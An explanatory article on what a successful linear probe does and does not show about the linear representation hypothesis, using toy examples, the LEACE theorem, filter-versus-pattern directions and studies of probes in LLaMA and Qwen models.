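# What a successful linear probe shows about the linear representation hypothesis

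## Linear probes and what the linear representation hypothesis claims

A linear probe is a small statistical model, usually a linear classifier or a linear regression, that researchers train to predict some property of a neural network's input from the network's internal activity. The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in the space of possible activity. Researchers often treat a successful probe as evidence for the hypothesis. For example, if a probe can detect from a language model's internal activity whether a text is in French, they may infer that the model has a "French direction". The strength of that inference depends heavily on what the hypothesis says, and people have meant rather different things by it.

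### How a linear probe works

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation, written here as h. It is a vector with d entries, or a point in d-dimensional space, where d is commonly in the hundreds or thousands.

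To train a probe, a researcher picks a layer of a trained network, runs labelled inputs through the network and records the layer's activation h for each input. The probe computes Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is an offset. Training adjusts W and b to match the labels as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no label, W is a single row of weights w, called the probe direction, and the probe predicts "yes" when w·h + b is above zero.

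The researcher then scores the probe on held-out examples, ones that played no part in its training. For categories the score is usually accuracy. For numerical labels it is R², the share of the label's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0.

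A network with only two numbers in its activation makes a workable example. Take two features, "about cats" and "happy", a pair that comes from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, with invented numbers:

| Text | Activation (h₁, h₂) | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | −0.5 | no cats |
| about cats | (1, 0) | 0.5 | cats |
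| happy | (1, 1) | −0.5 | no cats |
| happy and about cats | (2, 1) | 0.5 | cats |

Neither coordinate identifies cats by itself, but the combination with w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5 does so in all four texts. The same direction works equally well for regression, since h₁ − h₂ equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the four texts. If each prediction had missed by 0.1, the squared errors would add up to 0.04 against a total variation of 1, and R² would be 0.96.

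Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave linear probes their name and compared them to thermometers that take readings throughout a network without disturbing it. Others had trained classifiers on word vectors the year before. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes misclassified 99% of held-out images at the input and 31% at the last block of layers, and the error fell almost without interruption in between.

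That result seems odd because a later layer computes everything from the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information about the image than the raw pixels did. But the format of the information improves with depth. Alain and Bengio illustrate the importance of format with a photograph of a lion printed out as computer code, which contains all the information in the photograph but in a form that nobody could recognize quickly. A linear probe therefore measures whether a weighted sum can extract the information, which is a narrower question than whether the information is present. This explains why people came to connect probes with a hypothesis about format.

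Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the probe and the probing dataset, as well as on the original model and its training data. The same network may therefore get a different score with a different probing dataset.

### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to single words, support a kind of arithmetic in which king minus man plus woman gives a vector near queen. Researchers disagreed early on about how far this generalises. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one popular set of embeddings scored 75% on such analogy tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

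Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the pattern into a general hypothesis about networks. By the survey's count, five papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022, and 612 had done so by December 2025. The formulation of Elhage and colleagues is that each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and that when several features are present to degrees x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is their weighted sum:

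h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The features may be complicated, non-linear functions of the text or image. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The cat example fits the formula exactly, with (1, 0) for cats, (1, 1) for happiness, and their sum, (2, 1), for a text with both. The example also shows that each feature has two directions associated with it. Adding cats to a text moves its activation along the encoding direction, (1, 0), but the probe that detects cats uses (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away.

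Elhage and colleagues expect networks to represent features linearly mainly because each layer starts by taking weighted sums. The next layer can therefore pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, whereas a feature in another format would take several. They grant that non-linear formats are possible, and they describe their view that such formats are generally inefficient as an intuition. Their argument is stronger for features the next layer uses immediately than for other features.

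Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later criticized its definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he writes that it conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah cares about the mathematical sense, in which features combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling up. A feature could do both and still take up several dimensions. On Olah's account, a researcher who probes for one property chosen in advance would find a direction for it even then. Finding the direction therefore does not tell the researcher whether the feature is one-dimensional.

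### What counts as a feature

The hypothesis is about features, but "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat". It could be a property that humans understand, but this would exclude, for example, an unfamiliar chemical structure learned by a protein-folding network. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They had this last definition in mind while writing, though they admit it is slightly circular.

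Other researchers choose definitions that suit their purposes. Garg and colleagues include any function from texts to numbers, even one unrelated to any model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, work with concepts that can change in isolation, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes. Lee and colleagues include any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate. The phrase "a property of the input that a network may represent" is loose enough to cover all of these. Under that definition, a probe's label is a researcher's guess at such a property.

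Whether "all features are directions" is true depends on what counts as a feature. In the cat example, the texts that fit the label "cats or happy, but not both" sit at (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the other texts sit at (0, 0) and (2, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (1, 0.5), so no straight line can separate them, and every linear probe for this label fails. If any function of the input counts as a feature, the claim is therefore false even in this tiny network, but it is true if only "cats" and "happy" count.

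### Versions of the claim

The most important ambiguity is how many features the hypothesis covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak LRH, on which "some or many features" that networks use are directions, from a strong LRH, on which "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, regards the weak form as well supported and the strong form as speculative. A few solid cases are enough to establish the weak form, but no list of successes, however long, would establish the strong one. However, the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues observe, because a defender can reply to any counterexample that this feature wasn't one of the "some".

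A separate ambiguity concerns what "linear" means for a single feature. Park and colleagues find three readings in the literature:

- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as king and queen or man and woman, all point the same way.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read off the probability that the concept takes a given value.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

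They then prove that the readings connect. The simplest part of the proof concerns the final layer, where a language model turns the context into a vector λ and gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where γ(y) is the word's own vector. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If every such pair of words differs along one common direction, that direction serves as a linear readout for all of the pairs. The subspace reading, applied to word vectors, therefore implies the measurement reading.

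Park and colleagues support this result with experiments on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, where they find shared directions for a variety of concepts. The result is of limited help to most users of probes. The derivation relies on the formula for the output probabilities, so it covers the final layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, while much probing is done on middle layers. It also derives a readout from a shared direction, whereas someone with a successful probe wants to infer a shared direction from a readout. And a trained probe may not find the shared direction. Park and colleagues note that if French texts in the training data are disproportionately about men, a probe for French can pick up maleness too.

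Garg and colleagues draw a cleaner line. *Linear representation*, in their terms, is a claim about how activations are put together: h is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the formula from 2022. *Linear accessibility* is a claim about reading them: for each feature there is a probe vector b whose product with h gives the feature's value to within a small error. Write a for an encoding direction. The probe for feature i returns

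b_i·h = z₁(b_i·a₁) + z₂(b_i·a₂) + …

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the features' values. To read feature i correctly, the probe needs a product near 1 with that feature's own encoding direction and near 0 with everyone else's. The encoding directions don't need to be at right angles to each other, and in the cat example they aren't.

Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. Add a third feature to the example, "about travel", with encoding direction (0, 1). This equals the happy direction minus the cat direction, so a linear travel probe's reading for a pure travel text must equal its reading for a happy text minus its reading for a cat text. The probe should return 1 for the travel text and 0 for the other two, but 1 does not equal 0 minus 0, so at least one reading will be off by a third or more. Yet if only one feature is ever present at a time, a simple lookup recovers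 all three perfectly. Garg and colleagues show that this gap persists at scale, where the number of dimensions needed for linear readout grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once. A failed probe is thus compatible with linear representation, at least in a network that stores more features than it has dimensions.

The opposite gap matters more for the linear representation hypothesis. A probe can read a feature accurately even when the activations are not a weighted sum of feature directions. The definition of accessibility allows this because it restricts only the probe, not how the network arranges its activations.

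*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why a probe vector and a feature's encoding direction are different kinds of object. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation in the cat example and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, so that the network computes exactly what it did before. The encoding direction for "happy" changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), while the probe vector for "happy" stays at (0, 1). In general, a change of coordinates h → Ah sends an encoding direction a to Aa and a probe vector b to A⁻ᵀb, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Comparing the two therefore requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles and lengths in activation space, which is easy to overlook because both are stored as lists of d numbers.

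### A definition that a probe can satisfy

Lee and colleagues think the hypothesis, as people usually state it, is too vague to be false. Their replacement is a claim about a particular model M, a location l inside it, a feature f and a distribution D of inputs. The feature comes with a loss function, which measures how bad each wrong answer is, and a tolerance ε. The claim has two clauses.

- Formation: M linearly represents f at l over D if there are some W and b for which the average loss of Wh + b, over inputs from D, is at most ε.
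- Use: given such a representation, M uses it if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is one minus the accuracy. With ε set at 0.05, the formation clause requires 95% accuracy. A probe that reaches 97% on a large enough held-out sample from D satisfies the clause by definition, apart from sampling error.

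The proposal replaces the question "Is the LRH true?" with many smaller questions that can each be answered. A result about sentiment at layer 12 of one model no longer counts as evidence for a claim about truthfulness at layer 20 of another. The separation of formation from use is also overdue, since Belinkov had already complained that early work largely assumed that a model uses whatever a probe finds.

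But the formation clause is clear because it requires little. It is the measurement reading with a tolerance attached. It doesn't require that activations move in a constant direction when the feature changes, or that features add up, and it doesn't imply the arithmetic with kings and queens. Even a network that has learned nothing can satisfy it. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, the random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Anyone who disputes whether probes show linear representation must therefore mean something stronger than this clause.

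### How far up a probe reaches

The stronger things that people have in mind form a rough ladder:

1. A linear probe predicts the feature, within a stated error, on a stated dataset.
2. The feature varies along one direction, so that changing it moves the activation the same way whatever else is in the input.
3. The features under study account for most of the variation in the activations.
4. The model uses the feature's direction to produce its output.
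5. All the features that the model uses are directions.

The order is not strict in the middle, because a model could use a direction that carries only a hundredth of the variance. The claim about variance comes from *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), which defines a network as having a "linear world model" of a set of features when its activations are a linear function of those features plus a comparatively small remainder. The paper describes this as strictly stronger than linear decodability.

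A successful probe shows that a linear function of the activation predicts the feature, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems that the feature varies along one direction. The probe shows only that one number, w·h, tracks the feature, while the activation h has d dimensions. As the feature changes, the activation can bend or loop back on itself in the remaining d − 1 dimensions without changing the probe's score. This is especially easy to miss with a yes-or-no feature, because a straight line always connects two group averages. The test in that case is whether the line from kings to queens points in the same direction as the line from waiters to waitresses, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure.

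The variance claim can also be false when a probe succeeds. Suppose the cat network also has a third coordinate that varies a great deal but is unrelated to cats or happiness. The cat probe gives this coordinate no weight and still has a forward R² of 1, meaning that the activations predict the feature perfectly. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that the two features explain. If the four kinds of text are equally common, the original coordinates have a total variance of 0.75. If the third coordinate has a variance of 9.25, the reverse R² is only 7.5%. Probes that predict features from activations don't measure this.

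A probe also can't show whether the model uses the direction, because it works on recorded activations from a frozen network and doesn't affect the output. Testing that requires an intervention. Nor can a probe show that all features are directions, since each probe tests one label, and researchers choose labels they can name and collect data for. Smith suspects that some of a network's knowledge has no explicit representation anywhere in it, in which case there would be no label to try.

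## What a successful probe establishes

By definition, a successful probe establishes the bottom rung of that ladder, which is that a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the label on the data tested. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves what this implies about the activations themselves, while addressing the opposite problem of how to edit activations so that no linear probe can find a given concept in them.

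### The class averages differ

The theorem is that a linear probe can achieve a lower log loss than the best constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. A constant guess ignores the activation and gives the same probabilities every time. If 30% of the texts are about cats, the best constant guess is a 30% chance of cats for every text. With two equally common classes, the best constant guess has a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

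Suppose first that every class has the same average activation. Log loss is a convex function of the probe's output, so by Jensen's inequality its average over several outputs is never lower than its value at the average output. Because the probe is linear, its average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. Replacing every activation with its class average therefore cannot increase the loss. Since the class averages are all the same, the probe then gives the same answer for every example, so the original probe did no better than a constant guess.

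Now suppose that the averages differ, and take a yes-or-no label with a share p of yeses. Start from the best constant guess, which is a probe with w = 0, and consider a small change in w. The loss falls fastest if w moves along

p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for yes and no. This vector is zero only if the averages are equal. Otherwise, a small enough step along it beats the constant guess. Belrose and colleagues make the same argument for any number of classes.

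The label "cats or happy, but not both" from the cat example shows how strong the first half of the theorem is. Both of its classes average (1, 0.5), so a linear probe can't separate them or even improve on the constant guess. The theorem also provides a way to remove a concept. EleutherAI, the research group behind *LEACE*, explains in a blog post that neutralizing the line through the two class averages is necessary and sufficient to erase everything about a yes-or-no concept that a linear probe could use.

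A probe can beat the constant guess even if its average outputs for the two classes differ only slightly. If the outputs for two equally common classes form bell curves whose centres are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the probe is right only 52% of the time. By contrast, an accuracy of 97% shows that w·h falls on the correct side of a threshold for nearly every example.

A linear rule can also do well on the scores people usually report when no linear probe can beat a constant guess on log loss. Suppose every "no" text sits at 0 on a line, while nine in ten "yes" texts sit at 1 and the tenth sits at −9. Both classes average 0, yet the rule "yes if above 0.5" is right 95% of the time if the classes are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing),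 which would be 0.9 here. A probe that minimizes log loss wouldn't find this rule, because its best weight is zero, so the exception should rarely matter for probes that researchers train in the usual way.

A more common problem is that the averages may differ because of something other than the labeled concept. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) imagine a probe that identifies the grammatical category of words with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may only be detecting which word it is looking at. The averages for nouns and verbs would differ even in a network that represented only individual words. To test for this, Shen and colleagues reverse the regression. They predict activations from a set of features, then drop one group of features and measure how much worse the prediction gets. In the speech and text models they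 tested, grammatical and lexical features each contributed something the other did not. This is evidence that grammar is more than a by-product of word identity in these models, evidence that the original probe's score could not have provided.

### Two directions for one concept

The theorem guarantees a direction along which the class averages differ, but the probe's weight vector may point in a different direction. In the cat example the two directions were 45 degrees apart, and the angle can be much larger.

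Suppose that a network's activation is h = (s + kn, n). Here s is the concept, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and n is some unrelated quantity that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The number k controls how strongly n contaminates the first coordinate. With k = 3, there are four possible activations:

| s | n | Activation h | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 |
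| −1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−4, −1) | −4 | −1 |

Changing s from no to yes always moves the activation by (2, 0), so the encoding direction is (1, 0), which is also the direction from one class average to the other. But the first coordinate alone is a poor detector of s, because n affects it three times as much as s does. A threshold halfway between the class averages gets two of the four cases right, and no threshold gets more than three. The probe (1, −3) gets all four right because it uses the second coordinate to cancel n's effect on the first.

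For general k, the perfect probe is (1, −k), and the cosine between it and the encoding direction is 1/√(1 + k²). At k = 3 the cosine is 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees, and at k = 10 it is 0.10, an angle of about 84 degrees. Success guarantees only that the angle between the probe direction and μ₁ − μ₀ is less than 90 degrees. At exactly 90 degrees, the probe's average output would be the same for both classes, and Jensen's inequality would again rule out any improvement.

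The cosine also depends on the units of the coordinates, for the reason Yao and colleagues gave. If we multiply the second coordinate by 3, the perfect probe becomes (1, −1) and the cosine rises to 0.71, although the coordinates still carry the same information.

Confusing the two directions can make an attempt to remove a concept fail. If we delete each activation's component along the probe direction, (1, −3), the class averages still differ, so by the theorem a new linear probe can still beat the constant guess. Deleting the component along (1, 0) instead leaves only n and removes the concept completely.

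The probe direction need not be unique. If a network stores the same signal s twice, so that h = (s, s), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both perfect probes, even though they are at right angles. The encoding direction is (1, 1), halfway between them.

Neuroscientists, who also train linear classifiers on many measurements at once, ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal shows up in the measurements a pattern. Their first example is the case k = 1, with a heartbeat as the unrelated quantity. In their second, two experimental conditions differ in one channel and are identical on average in the other, yet the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice as much weight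 because it uses that channel to cancel noise the two share. The correlation with the correct label is 0.83 for the informative channel alone, 0.04 for the uninformative channel alone, and 0.92 for both together. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

They also show how to get from one direction to the other. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, the pattern that belongs to a probe w is

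a = Σw,

up to scale. In the example, with s and n independent and of equal variance, Σ has the rows (1 + k², k) and (k, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −k) gives (1, 0), as it should. In reverse, a least-squares probe for a yes-or-no label is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), again up to scale. Training thus begins, in effect, from the difference between the averages and tilts the probe away from directions in which the activations vary for other reasons. The tilt is zero if, for instance, all the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, which would be a surprising thing to find in a trained network.

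The conversion doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. If nouns and verbs differ on average only because they are different words, the pattern for "noun" will accurately describe that difference between words rather than a separate representation of part of speech.

### How far apart the directions are in language models

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the angle in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks and saved its activations along the way. They then inserted each saved activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Their probes predict from the saved activation whether the answer will be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for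 LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

Across 150 probes, covering every task at three layers of each model, the median cosine between a probe's weight vector and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. These values correspond to a k of about 3 or 4 in the two-coordinate example, so the example isn't an exaggeration.

They also report a median cosine of 0.99 between the pattern and the difference between the class averages. Algebra guarantees that these two vectors are the same up to scale for a least-squares probe, and one would expect logistic regression, which they used, to come close. The 0.99 is therefore less informative than the low cosines, which are the real empirical finding.

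The weight vectors were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. The median cosine between their weight vectors was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. Someone who treats a probe's weights as the direction will therefore get a somewhat different direction from a different sample of questions.

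A second study seems to offer a purer case, in which two sets of vectors classify about equally well but point in different directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) sorts Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to medical exam questions into three kinds: wrong facts, faulty logic, and "overthinking", where the model gets the question right on most attempts but fails in a long chain of reasoning. For each kind, Liu computed a contrastive vector, the average activation for correct answers minus the average for that kind of failure. Liu reports that trained probes told the three kinds apart with 51.2% accuracy and the contrastive vectors with 51.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

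Liu describes the probe vectors and the contrastive vectors as geometrically dissociated, with cosines of "0.23–0.54 vs. 0.82". The first range compares the probe vectors for different kinds of failure with one another, and 0.82 is the average cosine among the contrastive vectors. Neither figure compares a probe with its matching contrastive vector. The two sets must still differ, because identical sets would have identical cosines among themselves. If Liu measured both in the same coordinates, at least one probe must be 19 degrees or more from its contrastive vector, which is a much weaker result than a cosine of 0.23 between them would be.

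The near-tie in accuracy is also uncertain. Liu elsewhere attributes the 51.5% to a logistic regression trained on the 50 main dimensions of the activations. If so, the comparison is between two trained probes. In a separate test, a threshold along the contrastive direction for overthinking is right at most 58.6% of the time, while a trained probe reaches 81.5%. These scores may come from slightly different tasks, since Liu describes the first as separating overthinking from everything else and the second as separating it from correct answers. Still, the k = 3 example predicts a gap of this kind. Liu is right that decoding a concept doesn't identify a unique direction to intervene on, and h = (s, s) is enough to prove it. But the measurements by Mehrafarin and Konstas are cleaner evidence about real models.

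### What held-out data and nonlinear probes add

In a finite sample, the averages of two classes almost never coincide exactly, even if the labels are random. By the theorem, some linear probe will therefore beat the constant guess on its training data for practically any label. Only a test on held-out examples can show that the difference also exists in the population the sample came from.

In Liu's study, deleting the three contrastive directions from the activations reduced accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% when Liu computed the directions and tested the deletion on the same data. When Liu computed the directions on one half of the data and tested the deletion on the other half, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Liu attributes the larger drop to overfitting.

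A probe's score also depends on how researchers divide the data. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, a single chain of reasoning supplies around 200 very similar activations. They held out whole questions because, with a random split, a probe could have scored well by recognizing questions it had already seen. They also tested each probe on the 24 other tasks. For both models, 587 of the 600 probe-task combinations scored above chance, but the average AUROC fell to 0.66 for LLaMA and 0.63 for Qwen. The high score on the original task and the lower one elsewhere are both correct, but they measure performance on different datasets, which is why Lee and colleagues insist on naming the dataset in the claim.

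Another check is to train a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, on the same activations. If it does much better than the linear probe, the activations contain information that a weighted sum misses. In Liu's data, a small neural network scored slightly below the linear probe, and a classifier with curved boundaries raised the AUROC for detecting correct answers only from 0.720 to 0.734.

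If a linear probe scores as well as a nonlinear one, a linear readout suffices, at least if the nonlinear probe had enough data and training to find something better. The tie doesn't show what shape the activations form, because a linear probe can score perfectly on some curved sets of activations, and no nonlinear probe can improve on a perfect score.

### Why a linear readout still says more than a nonlinear one

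A defender of linear probes can still argue that they are more informative than expressive probes, because an expressive probe may compute the concept itself. Its success is then evidence about the probe rather than the representation. In the extreme case, a large enough neural network used as a probe on raw pixels can learn to recognize lions, but this doesn't show that the pixels represent lions in any interesting sense.

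In the cat example, a nonlinear probe can learn "cats or happy, but not both" perfectly by detecting the two features and combining them, even though the network stored only "cats" and "happy". A linear probe can't combine them this way, so its failure on this label and its success on "cats" are both informative about what the network stored. Nonlinear probes also have a reputation for memorizing their training labels, which the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, gives as one reason people prefer linear probes.

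Haufe and colleagues mention a different advantage, which is that a weighted sum resembles what a neuron does. The argument from Elhage and colleagues implies that the network's next layer could also read whatever a linear probe reads, whereas a deep nonlinear probe's success might depend on several steps of computation that the network never performs.

The reply is sound as a comparison between probes. A linear probe's success can't be explained by nonlinear computation in the probe, but the probe may still have done some linear computation. In the k = 3 example, no single coordinate of the network's activation equals s, so the probe has to subtract three times the second coordinate from the first to recover it. Two coordinates leave little scope for this, but a probe on a language model has thousands of weights with which to find a combination that works.

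## How a linear probe can succeed on a curved representation

As a feature's value changes, the activations trace a curve or surface that researchers call a representation manifold. A probe can also find a combination that works when this manifold is curved. Many of these successes are like approximating a curve with a straight line, but for some curves a linear probe can recover the feature with no error.

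### Straight lines over short stretches

Taylor's theorem limits how far a smooth curve can stray from its tangent, the straight line that touches it at a point. At a distance L from that point, the gap is at most

M L² / 2,

where M is the size of the curve's largest second derivative over the stretch, a measure of how sharply it bends. The possible error therefore grows in proportion to the curvature and to the square of the length.

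A linear probe that works over a narrow range of a feature is weak evidence of a straight representation, because nearly any smooth curve is close to straight over a short enough stretch. The Earth's surface, for example, falls about 8 centimetres below a tangent line after one kilometre, but about 785 metres after a hundred. Checking only the first kilometre would show that the surface is smooth at that scale, which would be true whether the Earth was round or flat.

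### An angle on a circle

Suppose a network represents an angle θ as the activation h = (cos θ, sin θ), which moves around a circle as θ changes. Suppose also that θ is uniformly distributed between −a and a radians, and that we train a linear regression to predict θ from h.

The first coordinate, cos θ, is the same for θ and −θ. It is therefore uncorrelated with θ, and the best probe gives it no weight. The prediction is c sin θ, where c = E[θ sin θ] / E[sin² θ] and E stands for the average over the range. Forward R², the probe's own score, is the squared correlation between θ and sin θ:

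forward R² = E[θ sin θ]² / (E[θ²] E[sin² θ])

Integrating gives E[θ sin θ] = (sin a)/a − cos a, E[θ²] = a²/3 and E[sin² θ] = 1/2 − (sin 2a)/(4a). For a half circle, a = π/2, so the three averages are 2/π, π²/12 and 1/2. Forward R² is then 96/π⁴, or about 0.986.

Reverse R² comes from regressing the activations on θ. The angle predicts none of the variance in the first coordinate. In the second, it predicts a share equal to forward R², because correlation is symmetric. Reverse R² is therefore forward R² multiplied by the second coordinate's share of the total variance. The total variance is 1 − ((sin a)/a)². For the half circle, the total is 0.595 and the second coordinate contributes 0.5, so reverse R² is 0.986 × 0.5/0.595 = 0.83.

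| Range of θ | Best prediction | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle (−π/4 to π/4) | 1.06 sin θ | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Half circle (−π/2 to π/2) | 1.27 sin θ | 0.986 | 0.83 |
| Whole circle (−π to π) | 2 sin θ | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The forward R² is 0.986 even though the activations cover half a circle. Most people would read a score that high as strong evidence that the network represents the angle linearly. Reverse R² is more sensitive to the bend, and its unexplained share of the variance rises from 4% to 17% when the arc grows from a quarter circle to a half. Forward R² falls less because the circle bends mostly into the first coordinate, which the probe doesn't use.

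The half-circle probe is typically off by about 6 degrees on the range it was fitted to, and held-out examples from that range would show a similar error. Outside that range it can fail completely. At θ = π the activation is (−1, 0). The probe predicts 0 because the second coordinate is 0, so it is wrong by half a turn.

Part of the failure on the whole circle comes from the choice of label. The label θ jumps from π to −π where the circle closes, while the activation barely changes, and no continuous probe could reproduce that jump. With cos θ and sin θ as the labels, forward and reverse R² would both be 1 for the same activations.

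The choice of label also affects how well a linear probe does on the half circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes an arc whose second coordinate is proportional to the feature's value z and whose first coordinate keeps the activation's length at 1. One such arc, (√(1 − z²), z) with z running from −1 to 1, traces the same half circle as before, but a linear probe reads z perfectly. The forward score of 0.986 for θ therefore reflected how the values of θ were spaced along the arc, not how much the arc bends.

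### Days of the week

Curvature is even harder to detect with a linear classifier than with linear regression. On the half circle, sin θ always increases with θ, so a linear classifier can perfectly separate points with θ above any given cutoff from those below it.

In an example with more than two classes, the seven days of the week lie in order at equal distances around a circle. This is an idealized version of an arrangement that Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). A linear softmax probe computes one weighted sum of the coordinates for each day, converts the seven sums into probabilities, and picks the most probable day.

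Suppose each day's weight vector is that day's point on the circle. A day's score is then the cosine of the angle between it and the true day. The true day scores 1, its two neighbours (51 degrees away) score 0.62, and the others score less, so the probe names every day correctly. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the probability of the right answer to 96%.

A single linear classifier can also separate the weekend from the weekdays. Along the direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday, those two days score 0.90 and no other day scores above 0.22, so any threshold between those values separates the two groups.

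But no line in the plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on one side of it must be consecutive. Of the 126 ways to label the seven days yes or no using both answers, only 42 put the yeses in a consecutive run. When the yeses are Monday, Wednesday and Friday, a linear classifier can get at most five of the seven days right, for instance by answering yes from Monday to Friday.

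A probe can identify every day but not this group of three, because it identifies the day by choosing the highest of seven scores, which is a nonlinear step. A program could look up the softmax probe's answer in a list of the three days, but that would be further computation on top of the weighted sums.

The probe's perfect accuracy also doesn't show that "one day later" has a single direction. The weekday circle badly fails the earlier kings-and-waiters test, because the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart, or nearly opposite.

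Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a general account of which labels succeed. If z is the feature's value, the part of the activation that represents it has the form

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … ,

where the u's are independent directions and the f's are functions of z. Leaving aside interference from other features, a linear probe can read any weighted sum of the f's, plus a constant, and no other function of z. On the circle the f's are cos θ and sin θ. Every weighted sum of those is a single wave, with one peak and one trough per turn, but a classifier for Monday, Wednesday and Friday would have to change its answer six times.

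This separation is impossible only when the loop lies in a plane. If the loop bends into other dimensions, the list of f's grows and more labels become separable. Modell and colleagues point out that the loops for days and months that Engels and colleagues found in the language model Mistral 7B bend into a third dimension. A probe for Monday, Wednesday and Friday might therefore do better on a real model than on the idealized circle.

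### A curve that a probe reads exactly

Both circle examples contain a clue to the curvature, since the angle probe fails outside its range and some groups of days can't be separated. A parabola is harder to detect. Suppose that a network represents a number t as

h = (t, t²).

The probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 returns exactly t for every value of t. Least-squares regression needs only three different values of t to find this probe, because no other combination of t, t² and a constant equals t at three points. A researcher could train the probe on values between 0 and 1, test it at 1,000 and find no error. The researcher could not tell from the probe's accuracy, even outside the training range, that the activations follow a parabola.

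With noisy data, extrapolation can fail, because an error of 0.001 in the weight on the second coordinate causes an error of 10 at t = 100. That error comes from estimating the weights imperfectly, so it would shrink with more data, unlike the half-circle probe's error at θ = π.

Reverse R² can respond to the curve. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between −a and a, the first coordinate has variance a²/3 and the second has variance 4a⁴/45. The two are uncorrelated, so a linear function of t predicts all of the first and none of the second, and

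reverse R² = 15 / (15 + 4a²).

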